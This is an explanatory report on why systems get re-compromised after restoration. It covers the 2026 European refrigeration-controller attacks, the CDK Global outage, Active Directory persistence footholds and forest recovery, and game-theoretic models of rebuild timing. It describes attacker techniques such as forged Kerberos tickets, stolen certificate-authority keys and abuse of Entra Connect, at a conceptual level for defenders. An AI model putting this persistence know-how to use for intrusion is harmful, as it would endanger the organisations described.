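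When a customer rebuilds all its own computers, that does not remove an intruder from its supplier's systems. In early November 2026, attackers targeted Coolworld, a refrigeration supplier, and interfered with cold rooms at France's national blood service. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA, FBI Urge Action to Protect Industrial Refrigeration Networks* (2026) reports that the rooms were set to 110°C. The attack affected three sites, according to The Indian Express' *How hackers took control of supermarket fridges across Europe*, but alarms alerted staff, who moved the blood products before any were lost.

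### A flaw that outlasts the first response

Overnight on 11–12 October 2026, attackers took control of refrigeration systems at around 700 sites in France, most of them supermarkets and other food shops. They used the defrost function, which normally melts ice off the cooling coils, to heat the equipment, and some units reached 50°C. The attack ruined food and started at least 15 fires, according to French authorities cited in *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (Martin, 2026).

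The attackers reached the controllers, the small computers that run the refrigeration, through management pages that were open to the internet. Some of the affected Danfoss controllers were old models that no longer received security updates. Others were still supported, but their owners had not installed the updates.

Restoring one of these devices can be quick. A butcher in Athens, whose refrigeration unit attackers hijacked in November, told Greek television that a technician regained control in two hours, according to The Korea Times' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know*. A factory reset also easily removes footholds, but it doesn't make a controller safer if the controller is still on the open internet. CERT-FR, the French government's incident-response centre, warned that a controller would remain vulnerable after a reset and would certainly be compromised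 again, according to Tom's Guide's *Cyberattaque des frigos de supermarchés*.

Attackers returned on 2 November. In *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe*, Martin (2026) counted more than 50 affected stores in Belgium, over a dozen in Ireland, Estonia, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, and fewer in Sweden. Later reports raised the total to at least 11 countries. According to Help Net Security's *Second wave of refrigeration cyberattacks hits European supermarkets*, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont said that he had confirmed the cause as the same flaw in the same kind of exposed management page, and that many of the freezers had no update available.

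Most of the stores attacked in November were probably new victims rather than re-infections, since the October attack fell mainly on France. The Korea Times places part of the first wave in Belgium and the Netherlands, but none of the reports names a store that attackers hit twice. Attackers hit different Carrefour shops in each wave, with 80 franchised stores hit in France in October and 15 stores in Belgium in November, according to The Straits Times' *European supermarkets rush to patch vulnerabilities after region-wide fridge hack*. The case is weaker evidence of re-infection than of how a well-publicised flaw can stay open for weeks while people are trying to close it.

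Defenders were trying to secure the systems between the two attacks. CERT-FR published an alert on 12 October and kept it up to date, and Danfoss stayed in contact with its customers throughout the three weeks. Sabcobel, a Belgian company that installs refrigeration equipment, told the Belga news agency that most of its customers had moved to a secure connection after the French attack. Its technicians still spent the night of the second attack disconnecting units. Christian Olofsson, who owns two ICA supermarkets in Sweden, was changing their security systems when the attackers struck.

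Slow repairs were one reason for the delay. Sabcobel's chief executive said that a thorough fix required physical changes to the refrigeration units as well as new software, so somebody had to visit every shop. Ownership also slowed the work, because all 23 of the ICA stores that attackers hit had equipment connected outside the chain's central network, where head office could not fix it. A refrigerator can also stay in use long after its manufacturer has stopped updating the software, as a researcher at the security firm Forescout explains in ITPro's *A freezer should never accept an instruction to heat to 50°C*.

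Disconnecting a controller from the internet is faster, and more owners did so after the second attack. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the search company Censys found 53% fewer exposed controllers of the affected types by 5 November. So nearly half were still reachable more than three weeks after the first attack and three days after the second.

Officials and researchers don't fully agree on what the flaw was. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the French refrigerators had been connected directly to the internet with default passwords, while Beaumont pointed to a software vulnerability. Danfoss had published fixes for some weaknesses in its controllers as early as 2025, but soon after the October attack, Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Une cyberattaque contre les systèmes frigorifiques paralyse des centaines de supermarchés français* (2026) found no public evidence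 that the intruders had used those weaknesses. Each explanation may be true of some devices. The cause matters for restoration because an update doesn't change a default password, and on many devices a factory reset restores it.

France has blamed the October attacks on a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which Iran denies. Nobody has established that the same group carried out the November attacks. If a different group did, they show that other attackers can exploit a flaw left open after the first attack.

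Investigators have found no sign of AI in either wave. A director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said this was not an AI attack, and an executive at the security company Darktrace said the techniques did not require AI. The attack needed little skill, but three weeks' warning was too short for many defenders.

### A second attack during restoration

CDK Global sells the software that about 15,000 North American car dealerships use to manage sales and repairs. On 19 June 2024 it shut down its systems because of a cyberattack. It brought some of them back later that day, but reported a second attack that evening and shut most of them down again. Many dealers worked on paper until around the start of July.

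CDK's public statements did not explain how the attacker got in on either occasion, so it is unclear whether the company lost its systems again within hours because it had restored them too early. The intruder may have kept a foothold or a password, or may have returned through the original flaw. The second incident could also have been a part of the first attack that CDK had not yet noticed. The case does show that a company can have to abandon a restoration on the day it begins, and that the second outage can last far longer than the first.

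### What repeat-attack figures count

In Barracuda's survey, 31% of ransomware victims had suffered more than one successful attack within a year. Chance alone would produce a similar number, so the figure doesn't show that attackers often return to earlier victims.

Barracuda's survey provides no evidence that one attack makes another more likely. In the survey, 57% of organisations suffered at least one attack in a year, and 31% of those victims suffered two or more. If attacks fell at random and an earlier attack didn't affect the risk of another, there would have to be an average of about 0.84 attacks per organisation for 57% to be hit. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for random events, about 36% of victims would then suffer two or more, slightly above Barracuda's figure. Some organisations are easier targets than others, but allowing for this raises the share of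 repeat victims expected by chance. Re-infection could still be common, since many of the second attacks could be returns by the same intruder, while other victims improved their defences enough to bring the total down.

The figure also mixes different events. A survey of this kind would record the automotive supplier as a repeat victim, but only the BlackCat attack was a re-infection, because the Hive attacker struck before staff had restored anything. A ransomware survey would leave out Trivy, because nobody encrypted Aqua's files or demanded a ransom for them.

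Mandiant found that 30% of ransomware operations began from an earlier compromise, which comes closer to measuring retained access. But that figure includes criminals who bought their access from someone else, and it counts victims whether or not they had restored anything between the earlier compromise and the ransomware. To measure re-infection, researchers would have to follow individual systems from the day they were restored and record when and how each was next compromised.

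## Why Active Directory can re-infect a restored network

Staff can isolate a restored Windows machine from most of the network for a few days, but employees can't do much with it until it reconnects to a domain controller. If the attacker controls the company's Active Directory, they regain control of the machine when it reconnects, however carefully staff rebuilt it.

### What the directory controls

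Active Directory is a database of a company's users, computers and groups, and the permissions each has over the others. A computer that belongs to the directory has its own account and password, as an employee does. Servers called domain controllers use the database to check each login and decide what the user may open. Administrators also use the directory to distribute group policies, which are sets of settings and scripts that member computers download and apply automatically. A single policy can install a program on every laptop in the company.

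Large companies often divide the directory into domains, perhaps one for each region, which together form a forest. Each domain normally has several controllers so that people can still log in when one fails. A writable controller holds a full copy of its domain's database and accepts changes to it. The controllers continually copy these changes to one another through replication. If an attacker adds an administrator account on one controller, the account soon appears on all the others in the domain, including a newly rebuilt controller that replicates with a compromised one.

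Anyone who controls Active Directory has privileged access to every system and user it manages, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Detecting and Mitigating Active Directory Compromises* (2024), a joint guide by six government agencies from five countries. The guide explains that any ordinary user can read enough of the directory to find its weaknesses, and that the permissions are so complex that intruders sometimes understand a company's directory better than its own staff.

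Microsoft's *How cyberattackers exploit domain controllers using ransomware* (2025) reports that intruders reached a domain controller in more than 78% of the human-operated attacks the company had seen, meaning those that a person directs from a keyboard. In more than 35%, a domain controller was the main machine from which the ransomware spread.

Re-infection through Active Directory can also be fast. The DFIR Report's *Cat's Got Your Files* (2025) describes a Lynx ransomware attacker who reached a domain controller ten minutes after first logging in. The attacker already had a domain administrator's password, probably bought from an access broker, so the ten minutes doesn't include the time needed to get one. An attacker who still has such a password can return to a restored network just as quickly.

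Suppose staff wipe a laptop, install Windows from a trusted copy and join it to the domain. The laptop then gives the domain's administrators full rights, downloads the group policies and starts accepting logins that the domain controllers have approved. An attacker with a domain administrator account can now log in without exploiting any flaw in the laptop, so the time to re-compromise (C) is zero.

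### Footholds in the directory itself

An attacker who has controlled a directory can leave footholds that don't depend on any one machine. None of the three obvious remedies removes every foothold. The last column of the table is for a backup made before the intrusion.

| Foothold | Does resetting passwords remove it? | Does rebuilding machines remove it? | Does restoring the directory remove it? |
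|---|---|---|---|
| Forged login tickets | Only if staff reset the krbtgt account twice | No | No, because the backup usually contains the stolen key |
| Added accounts and permissions | Partly: the attacker loses the account's password, but added permissions remain | No | Yes |
| Altered group policies | No | No | Yes, if staff also restore the policy files |
| Stolen certificate-authority key | No | No | No |

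Forged tickets exploit the system that lets Windows users reach multiple servers without retyping their password. When an employee logs in, a domain controller gives their computer an encrypted ticket, which the computer presents whenever the employee wants to use another server. The controller encrypts these tickets with a key derived from the password of krbtgt, a built-in account that nobody logs in with, and treats any ticket encrypted with that key as genuine. An attacker who has stolen the key can therefore create a ticket in anyone's name, including an administrator's.

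Genuine tickets last ten hours by default. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, one popular forging tool makes tickets that last ten years. Defenders can look for server access requests with no matching login, since a forged ticket skips that step, but careful attackers make their tickets hard to distinguish from real ones.

Restoring an old backup doesn't help because Windows never changes the krbtgt password automatically. *Cyber Attacks and Remediation*, a guide from France's national cybersecurity agency (ANSSI), warns that an attacker may be able to use the key several years after copying the database. If a firm last changed the password in 2023 and an attacker stole the key this month, every backup made since that change contains the stolen key.

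Accounts that the attacker has added or altered can be hard to find. The attacker may create a new administrator, or give an ordinary existing account the right to reset an administrator's password. Some groups are also more powerful than their names suggest. ANSSI points out that print operators can load printer drivers onto domain controllers, so a malicious driver could extract the passwords of privileged accounts. Deleting an unwanted permission may not remove it permanently, because Windows regularly reapplies a template of permissions to its most privileged accounts. If the attacker has altered the template, the permission comes back.

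An altered group policy can compromise a rebuilt machine even if nobody logs in to it. If the attacker has added a malicious script to a policy that covers the whole domain, each new machine downloads and runs the script after joining. Windows stores part of each policy in the Active Directory database and part in a shared folder on the domain controllers, so staff must check or restore both.

Many companies also run a certificate authority, a server that issues digital certificates which employees and machines can use instead of passwords. An attacker who copies its private key can issue certificates in anyone's name. These certificates work until somebody revokes them, even if the person's password changes. The theft is easy to miss, because the usual log entry for a backup doesn't appear when somebody copies only the key and its certificate. Staff have to replace the authority's key and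 stop accepting certificates signed with the old one. Companies can prevent the theft by keeping the key in a hardware security module, a device that doesn't let anyone copy it out.

An attacker who has copied the whole database has a scrambled version of every user's and computer's password, and on some networks can log in with the scrambled version directly. Restoring an old backup also makes stolen passwords work again, even if staff have since changed them. Computers normally change their own passwords every 30 days, but the controllers don't enforce this, so a password that a computer hasn't changed for years still works.

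The Active Directory database holds a set of backup keys that can't be changed. Windows uses them to recover data that users have encrypted, such as saved passwords, so an attacker who has the keys can keep decrypting such data indefinitely. The only remedy Microsoft supports is to create a new domain and move every user to it. Few firms could do that during an outage, so many will have to accept the risk for a while and concentrate on the keys and accounts that would let the attacker log in.

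### Restoring a forest

Staff must first choose a backup, and Microsoft's *Active Directory Forest Recovery* recommends one from a few days before the failure. That is sensible after a botched upgrade, but intruders have often been inside the network for two weeks or more before anyone notices, so the backup may well contain their accounts.

Staff can open a backup and search its accounts without restoring it, which helps them find a backup made before the intrusion. To restore that backup, they need the administrator password that was in force when it was made. Microsoft therefore advises firms to store old administrator passwords safely for as long as they keep the matching backups.

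Staff next isolate the forest by shutting down every writable domain controller before any restored one returns to service, because a single compromised controller could replicate the attacker's changes into the recovered directory. They disconnect the network cable of a physical server or move a virtual one to a separate network. Confirming that every controller is off can be hard in a forest spread over many sites. Later steps provide some protection by replacing the keys that an old controller would need to replicate, but Microsoft says that only taking the controllers offline guarantees that none of them will replicate.

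Staff then restore one writable controller in each domain, starting with the domain at the root of the forest. They check its data and, if it is damaged, start again with another backup. The restored shared folder becomes the master copy of the group policy files, which all later controllers will use.

While this controller is isolated, staff reset the passwords of every administrative account. They also delete the records of all the other controllers in the domain, so that the restored one no longer treats them as partners. They then reset the controller's own password and the krbtgt password twice each. After a security breach, they may also reset the passwords that link the domain to others. If they think ordinary accounts were compromised, they need to plan a password reset for every user.

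Restoring Active Directory from a backup can also give new employees somebody else's access. File permissions refer to each account by an identification number. If a firm hired an accountant after the backup, restoring the directory deletes the accountant's account but may leave its permissions on the payroll files. A new employee could later receive the same number and the same access. To avoid this, Microsoft instructs staff restoring the directory to skip 100,000 numbers.

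Staff connect the restored controllers from each domain on an isolated network and check that they replicate correctly. They join these controllers to the production network only after that check, then make a new backup and install the remaining controllers, which copy their data from the restored ones.

This procedure restores a controller's operating system as well as its data, so it also restores any malware hidden in the backup. ANSSI recommends a more thorough method. Staff copy the directory's data to a temporary controller, compare that controller before and after the copying for anything suspicious, and clean the data. They then install new controllers from scratch and copy the cleaned data to them. The new controllers never connect to the old ones. By keeping the existing data, the firm avoids losing weeks of changes, but staff have to find every harmful account and permission in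 it.

A firm can avoid an outage by replacing its domain controllers one at a time, but the attacker may then compromise the new ones as they join. ANSSI warns that an attacker who keeps a foothold on even one controller can retake the directory immediately. It also wants staff to clean every domain in a forest at the same time, because an attacker could otherwise use an uncleaned domain to retake a clean one.

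The fastest of the three plans in ANSSI's guide is less thorough. It is meant for firms that need critical services back as soon as possible, and it includes a new krbtgt key and the removal of known access, but not the reinstallation of the controllers. A hospital that can't admit patients might reasonably choose it. Its staff should then treat the directory as restored but not clean, and schedule the rest of the work.

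### Why the krbtgt key needs two resets

A domain controller keeps the two most recent krbtgt passwords. When it receives a ticket, it tries the current key and, if that fails, the previous one. Users can therefore keep working after a reset with the tickets they already have, but an attacker can also keep using tickets forged with the previous key.

Suppose the attacker has stolen a key, K0. After one reset, the controllers accept a new key, K1, as well as K0, so tickets forged with K0 still work. After a second reset, they accept only K2 and K1, so those tickets fail, even if the attacker gave them a ten-year lifetime.

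Staff can't always do the second reset immediately after the first, because the new key has to reach every controller. If they reset the password again too soon, a controller that missed the first change may stop replicating with the others. CISA's *Reset Kerberos Ticket Granting Ticket (KRBTGT) Password Twice CM0050* therefore tells them to check that replication is healthy before they start.

Waiting between resets also gives genuine tickets time to expire. After ten hours, every genuine ticket made with K0 has normally expired and users have new ones made with K1, so the second reset doesn't cut anyone off. The krbtgt instructions in Microsoft's *AD Forest Recovery* require a wait of ten hours, or longer if the firm has lengthened its ticket lifetimes. Without the wait, users and applications all have to log in again at once, which can overload the controllers. Some systems that don't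 run Windows can't get a new ticket until the old one expires, according to the Microsoft engineers Shaikh and Garg.

Advice on Microsoft's websites conflicts on whether staff should wait between two resets of the krbtgt password after an attack. According to one answer on the support-forum page *Reset krbtgt Password*, they need to wait only for replication, and two rapid resets are desirable if they suspect a compromise. Shaikh and Garg think a ten-hour gap greatly reduces disruption but may not improve security.

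On a live network, the gap can make security worse. During those ten hours, an attacker can still use K0 to forge an administrator's ticket, then use that ticket to copy K1 from the database. The second reset cancels K0, but K1 remains valid as the previous key, so the attacker can keep forging tickets. Aqua may have had a similar problem when it replaced Trivy's credentials gradually.

The disagreement matters less in an isolated recovery, because the attacker can't reach the restored controller, no employee is using a ticket that needs protecting, and the domain has no other controller to replicate with. Waiting is then safe, but it achieves little and delays the recovery by ten hours.

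Even two well-timed krbtgt resets won't keep out an attacker who has another foothold. If they still have administrator rights, they can copy the new key. Shaikh and Garg say Microsoft's recovery teams reset krbtgt only after making sure they have closed all the back doors.

### The cloud directory

Many companies link Active Directory to Entra ID, Microsoft's cloud directory, so that employees can use one password for office computers and online services. Entra Connect, a program on a server in the company's network, keeps the two directories synchronised. By default, it has a local account that can read everyone's scrambled passwords and a cloud account that can create users and set their passwords.

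An attacker who gains administrative access to the Entra Connect server can extract the passwords of the two accounts it uses, one in Active Directory and one in the cloud. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that the attacker could then use the cloud account to set a global administrator's password and take control of all the company's Microsoft cloud services.

Restoring the local directory doesn't reverse this. Entra ID is a separate database, so an administrator account that the attacker created there remains after the restoration. The attacker may be able to use that account to reach rebuilt machines through a cloud tool such as Intune, as in the Stryker attack, without going through a domain controller. Cleaning only the cloud side doesn't work either while the attacker still controls the Entra Connect server, because they can use it to change cloud passwords again.

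In another arrangement, a local server signs a statement that an employee has logged in, and cloud services accept it. An attacker who steals the signing key can forge these statements for any user. The forged statements still work after the user changes their password, and they can bypass a second login check, such as a code sent to a phone, if the cloud service relies on the local server to confirm that check. Attackers used this technique in the SolarWinds supply-chain attack and in many compromises since. To invalidate all existing statements, staff must replace the signing certificate twice in quick succession.

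Some companies also have a separate krbtgt key for cloud logins. Shaikh and Garg explain that staff must use a different command to replace it, so two resets of the ordinary krbtgt account are not enough.

ANSSI says staff should reinstall the Entra Connect server along with the domain controllers. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that firms use separate administrator accounts for Active Directory and Entra ID, and never synchronise privileged accounts between them. An attacker who took over an Active Directory administrator's account would then not automatically have an administrator's account in the cloud.

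### Machines first or directory first

The hypothetical firm with 1,000 Windows machines needs eight hours to rebuild one and ten days to rebuild them all. Suppose an attacker has stolen the krbtgt key, and staff discover the attack immediately and know when the attacker got in.

Microsoft doesn't give durations for its procedure, so we assume that recovering the directory takes two days: 12 hours to choose and check a backup, 12 to restore and clean the first controller, 10 to wait between krbtgt resets, and 14 to test the result and install more controllers. We also assume that staff can't rebuild other machines during this time.

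If staff restore the machines before Active Directory, the first machine is back in use after eight hours and all 1,000 are back by day 10. But each machine has rejoined a directory that the attacker still controls. Staff recover the directory on days 11 and 12. Because the attacker could have entered any of the machines since they rejoined, staff then rebuild them all again, which takes until day 22.

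| | Machines first | Directory first |
|---|---|---|
| First rebuilt machine in use | After 8 hours | After 2 days and 8 hours |
| Directory clean | Day 12 | Day 2 |
| All machines rebuilt once | Day 10 | Day 12 |
| All machines clean | Day 22 | Day 12 |

A firm that starts with the machines gets the first of them back two days sooner but takes ten days longer to recover fully. More generally, if the directory takes *D* days and the machines take *M*, the firm needs *D* + 2*M* days if it starts with the machines and *D* + *M* if it starts with the directory. The extra time is *M*, so it is greatest for firms with the most machines to rebuild.

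If the attacker did not use the stolen key, the second rebuild would be unnecessary. But staff would have to check each machine to confirm that, and checking may be no faster than rebuilding. At LA Metro's pace of fewer than 82 servers a day, checking 1,000 machines would take more than 12 days.

The firm can do better with separate teams for the directory and the machines. One team starts rebuilding machines immediately but keeps them off the domain while the other recovers the directory. By the end of day 2, about 200 rebuilt machines are ready to join a clean directory, and the last of the 1,000 joins on day 10. The recovery takes roughly as long as the slower of the two jobs, so the firm has little reason to rejoin machines early. Employees still have to wait two days for their normal logins, although some could use a rebuilt laptop for web-based work in the meantime.

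ANSSI's general order of work also puts the directory before the other machines. Defenders contain the attacker, remove them from the systems that control the network, and then use those systems to clean everything else.

### Evidence of re-infection through the directory

Vendors describe this kind of re-infection as common, but they offer little public evidence. Cohesity, which sells backup and recovery products, warns of a "reinfection loop" in which still-infected servers bring threats back into a restored directory within minutes. *Cloud Isolation for Active Directory Forest Recovery*, an article on the IT news site Petri, says that organisations that restored compromised directories often reinfected themselves, and cites reviews of real incidents. Neither claim includes a named victim or a count of cases.

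ThreatDown's *Understanding ransomware reinfection*, a security vendor's case study, attributes repeat attacks to access that survives the first clean-up. That access could be a stolen password or a backdoor on a single machine, so it doesn't have to involve Active Directory.

Among the documented cases, the automotive supplier's comes closest to showing re-infection through Active Directory, because attackers reached its domain controllers both before and after the restoration. But the last attacker could still enter through the exposed server, and Sophos's account doesn't establish that they used anything left in the directory.

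The evidence for the footholds themselves is better. The six agencies say they have observed the techniques in their guide, and they warn that sophisticated attackers may remain inside a directory for months or years. They also report that many of these footholds survive the usual efforts to remove an intruder. This makes re-infection through the directory a serious risk, but nobody has published how often it happens after a restoration. Victims rarely release a full technical account, and a well-forged ticket leaves few traces.

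Cohesity's "within minutes" is plausible only if the attacker still has privileged access to the directory or can regain it. An infected server can't change a restored directory if staff have replaced the privileged passwords and keys and removed the attacker's permissions. But if a directory administrator logs in to that server, the attacker can copy the administrator's credentials from its memory and use them on the directory straight away. ANSSI therefore wants these administrators to log in only to the machines that control the directory, with no exceptions. In the invented firm, they would have to follow that rule throughout the ten days it takes to rebuild everything else, even when a colleague needed urgent help with a machine that hadn't been cleaned.

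## The race for a single system

The value of faster restoration depends on how soon the attacker returns. In the simplest case, a single server that no other machine on the network can infect alternates between being restored, which takes time R, and staying clean for time C until the next compromise.

### The clean share

Over many cycles, the server's clean time is the sum of all the C periods, and the total time is the sum of all the C and R periods. Dividing both sums by the number of cycles turns them into averages, so in the long run

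clean share = C / (C + R),

where C and R are now mean times. In *A New Approach to Modeling and Analyzing Security of Networked Systems* (2014), Da, Xu and Xu use the complement of this formula, R / (C + R), for the long-run probability that a computer is compromised.

If restoration takes 10 days and the attacker needs 60 days to get back in, the server is clean for 60 of every 70 days, or about 86% of the time. If the attacker needs only an hour, the server is clean for one hour in every 241, or about 0.4% of the time.

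| Time to re-compromise (C) | R = 10 days | R = 5 days | R = 1 day | R = 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 86% | 92% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 10 days | 50% | 67% | 91% | 99.6% |
| 1 day | 9% | 17% | 50% | 96% |
| 1 hour | 0.4% | 0.8% | 4% | 50% |

Cutting the restoration time, R, from ten days to five is a large achievement for most firms. But if the attacker returns within an hour, it only increases the server's clean time from about 36 hours a year to about 72, which is still too little for the server to be useful. To keep the server clean 90% of the time, R can be at most a ninth of C, the time the attacker takes to return. That allows nearly a week for restoration if C is 60 days, but less than seven minutes if C is an hour.

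The formula uses only averages, so it gives the same result for very different patterns of re-infection. Suppose C alternates between one day and 119 days, and R is always ten days. The mean of C is 60 days and the server is still clean 86% of the time, but after every second restoration it is re-infected within a day. Averaging the clean shares of the short and long cycles, 9% and 92%, would give 51%, which is wrong because it weights them equally even though the long cycles take up most of the time.

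### What sets the time to re-compromise

Da and colleagues treat when an attack arrives separately from whether it succeeds. If attacks come from one source, and are independent and equally likely to succeed, the mean C is the mean time between attacks divided by the chance that each one succeeds. An attacker who tries once an hour and succeeds once in 1,440 attempts needs 60 days on average. If the attacker automates and tries once a minute, the mean C falls to one day. With a ten-day restoration, the clean share falls from 86% to 9%.

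An attacker probably gains less from repetition than this arithmetic implies. An exploit that fails against a server will usually fail again if nothing on the server has changed, so the second attempt is not independent of the first. Faster attempts help more when each one is different, as when the attacker is guessing passwords. Da and colleagues allow for some dependence between attacks, but they acknowledge that fully adaptive and coordinated attacks can violate their assumptions.

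### When the cycles change

The clean-share formula assumes that every cycle is statistically like the last. This is reasonable if staff keep restoring the same vulnerable server and attackers keep finding it, but not once staff close the entry route.

Suppose an attacker retakes a server an hour after each of the first two restorations, and each restoration takes ten days. During the third, staff find and fix the flaw, and nobody gets in again that year. The server is compromised or under repair for 30 days and clean for the other 335, or 92% of the year. The formula, applied to measurements from the first two cycles, would have predicted that the server would be clean for only 0.4% of the year.

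Each cycle can also be worse than the last. A returning attacker knows the network better and may have copied more passwords, which shortens C. Staff who have rebuilt a server twice may do it faster the third time, or exhaustion may slow them down.

In *Modeling and Performance Evaluation of Computer Systems Security Operation* (2001), Guster and Krivulin calculate the share of time spent in recovery by dividing the mean time needed to handle an attack by the mean time between attacks. They tell managers to update this figure after each change to the system, because new countermeasures may change how often attacks occur.

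Their ratio can be read as a share of time only if handling an attack takes less time than the average gap between attacks. If an attack arrives every five days and takes ten to handle, staff fall further behind with each one. Guster and Krivulin also find that, over a long series of attacks, the longest procedure determines how quickly incidents are handled, because one team can investigate a new incident while another is still restoring the last. This finding is useful for a security department but less so for one server, where restoration has to wait for the investigation and most of the delays add up.

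### A game of hidden moves

In the cases so far, staff noticed each compromise and repaired it. If an intruder stays hidden, staff can only rebuild the server or replace its passwords from time to time as a precaution. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this contest as a game.

A defender and an attacker compete for one resource, such as a server, a password or an encryption key. Either can take control at any time by making a move, which has a cost. For example, the defender might reinstall a server, and the attacker might break in again. Neither sees the other's moves, and a player finds out who had control only by moving, so players sometimes make a move to retake something they already hold. A player's score is the share of time they control the resource, minus their average spending on moves.

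Suppose both players move at regular intervals, each starting at a random time. The defender moves *a* times a day and the attacker *b* times.

If the defender is faster, the attacker moves in a fraction *b*/*a* of the intervals between rebuilds. Each move comes, on average, halfway through the interval, so the attacker holds the server for the remaining half. The attacker's share is therefore *b*/(2*a*), and the defender's is 1 − *b*/(2*a*). If the defender is slower, the same reasoning with the roles reversed gives the defender a share of *a*/(2*b*).

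If a defender rebuilds a server weekly and an attacker breaks in daily, the defender holds the server for an average of half a day after each rebuild, which is 1/14 of the time, or about 7%. If the defender rebuilds hourly instead, the attacker holds the server for an average of half an hour a day, so the defender holds it for 1 − 1/48 of the time, or about 98%.

*BG-FlipIn* (2025), by Jiao, Chen and Hong, builds on these formulas by adding an insider who steals or leaks part of whatever the defender holds. If the insider leaks 10%, the defender who rebuilds hourly protects about 88% instead of 98%. Rebuilding more often could not raise that above 90%.

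### When attacking stops paying

A move's cost and reward are easiest to compare when both are measured in days of control. If a break-in costs the attacker the value of ten days of control, it is worthwhile only if they can expect to keep the server for longer than that.

van Dijk and colleagues calculate the rates at which neither player could do better by changing their own rate alone, known as a Nash equilibrium. Suppose a rebuild costs the defender one day of control and a break-in costs the attacker one and a half. The defender then rebuilds every three days, the attacker breaks in every four and a half, and the defender holds the server two-thirds of the time. The attacker's gains exactly cover their costs.

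The player with cheaper moves has a large advantage. If a rebuild costs ten times as much as a break-in, the defender controls the server only 5% of the time at equilibrium. The defender could rebuild more often, but the extra control would not be worth the expense. The researchers therefore recommend making rebuilds cheap, for example by running servers as virtual machines that staff can replace from a clean copy.

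A defender who rebuilds the server often enough can make attacking it unprofitable. An attacker who doesn't know when the rebuilds happen keeps the server, on average, for at most half the time between rebuilds. If a break-in is worthwhile only when it gains more than ten days of control, such an attacker should give up once the defender rebuilds more often than every 20 days.

This deterrent depends on the attacker wanting lasting control. The attackers who wiped Stryker's computers needed access only long enough to send the command, and an intruder who copies a customer database in an hour still has the data even if the company rebuilds the server that afternoon. A government-backed group may also accept losses that a criminal would not. The equilibrium rates are uncertain too, because they assume that both players choose well. *FlipThem*, a later extension of the game by Laszka, Horvath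 and colleagues, cites experiments in which people playing against computers found good timing difficult.

### An attacker who learns the schedule

Regular rebuilds are a good defence only if the attacker can't tell when they happen. If a firm rebuilds its server every Sunday at midnight, an attacker who knows the schedule can break in just after midnight and keep control until the next rebuild. The defender then controls the server almost none of the time, compared with half the time on average if the attacker broke in once a week at a random time.

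Hourly rebuilding would not restore the defender's share of control if the attacker could break in immediately after every rebuild, but the attacker would have to break in 24 times a day and might give up. An informed attacker controls the system for nearly the whole interval between rebuilds instead of half of it, so the defender has to rebuild twice as often to deter them. If a break-in is worthwhile only when it yields more than ten days of control, the defender has to rebuild at least every ten days instead of every 20. The defender gains overall only if a rebuild takes fewer resources than a break-in.

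An attacker doesn't need to know the schedule in advance. In *QFlip* (2019), Oakley and Oprea tested a program that learned to play FlipIt by trial and error. It started with no information about its opponent's strategy, but each time it moved, it learned when the opponent had last moved. Against an opponent with a regular schedule, it learned to move immediately afterwards, and the researchers proved that it would settle on this strategy. They suggest that a real intruder could get the same information from a server's logs, which may record the last rebuild or change of keys. The program played a simulated game and didn't have to break into anything, so the result is evidence about how easily an attacker could learn a timetable, but it provides little evidence about how quickly they could exploit it.

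By rebuilding at random times, a defender can keep an attacker from using the time of the last rebuild to predict the next. The usual choice is an exponential distribution for the time between rebuilds, which makes a rebuild equally likely in the next hour whether the last one was yesterday or a month ago.

For a regular attacker against a random defender, Laszka and colleagues give the attacker's share of the time as (*b*/*a*)(1 − e^(−*a*/*b*)). If both move once a week on average, the attacker holds the server for 63% of the time and the defender for 37%. A regular defender would get almost nothing against an attacker who can see the schedule, and 50% against one who can't. Random rebuilding falls short of that 50% because some rebuilds come close together, which wastes effort, and others leave long gaps.

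van Dijk and colleagues found in simulations that defenders did better if they waited for a fixed period after each rebuild before the random wait began. Neither method saves a slow defender. One who rebuilds at random times, about once a week, still holds the server for only 7% of the time against a daily attacker.

Random timing also fails if the attacker can see each rebuild as it happens. In FlipIt, even an informed attacker has to make a move, which lowers their score, to learn when the defender last moved. A real intruder may notice a rebuild without doing anything, because their hidden program stops responding or their stolen password stops working. They can then start breaking in again straight away, without having to predict when the rebuild would happen.

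The defender's only protection in that case is the time the new break-in takes. If the break-in takes six hours and the defender rebuilds once a day, the server is clean for a quarter of the time, ignoring the time spent rebuilding. If the defender rebuilds every five hours, the attacker never finishes. Staff could rebuild this often without interrupting the service by keeping several copies of the system and rebuilding them in turn.

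### Several resources at once

An attacker often has more than one way to get what they want. Laszka and colleagues extend FlipIt to several resources and consider two cases. In one, the attacker needs to control only one of them, as when three administrators' passwords each open the same database. In the other, the attacker needs all of them at once, as when a database requires three separate keys.

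The two cases call for opposite schedules. Suppose both players move against each of three resources at random times and at the same average rate. The attacker treats each resource separately.

If the attacker needs only one password, the defender needs all three to be safe at the same time. When each is safe half the time and the defender replaces them at separate random times, all three are safe 12.5% of the time. Replacing them together raises this to 25% with the same number of replacements. With ten passwords, the figures are 0.1% and 9%. This supports the advice to cancel stolen credentials together, though for a different reason than in the Trivy attack.

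If the attacker needs all three keys, the defender should replace them at separate times, because one safe key is enough to keep the attacker out. The attacker does best by stealing all three at once. Against staggered replacements, this gives the attacker full control 25% of the time, compared with 12.5% if they steal the keys separately.

A firm may not know which case it is in, because two keys may look like independent safeguards until staff discover that the same administrator account can read both. The model also treats each theft as a separate task that takes a fixed amount of effort, but an intruder on a real network can use one machine to reach the next.

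### How well the game fits

In FlipIt, moves take no time. That makes frequent rebuilding look better than it is, because a real server is out of service while staff rebuild it.

Suppose an attacker breaks in once every 30 days, a rebuild takes eight hours, and a break-in attempted during a rebuild fails. The last column of the table gives the share of time the server is both clean and in service.

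| Time between the start of one rebuild and the next | Clean share if rebuilds are instantaneous | Clean and in service if rebuilds take 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 98% | 66% |
| 5 days | 92% | 86% |
| 7 days | 88% | 85% |
| 30 days | 50% | 50% |

If rebuilds are instantaneous and cost doesn't matter, rebuilding more often is always better. If each rebuild takes eight hours, the best interval in this example is about four and a half days, and rebuilding daily is worse than rebuilding weekly. Shorter rebuilds raise the best achievable share and make frequent rebuilding more worthwhile.

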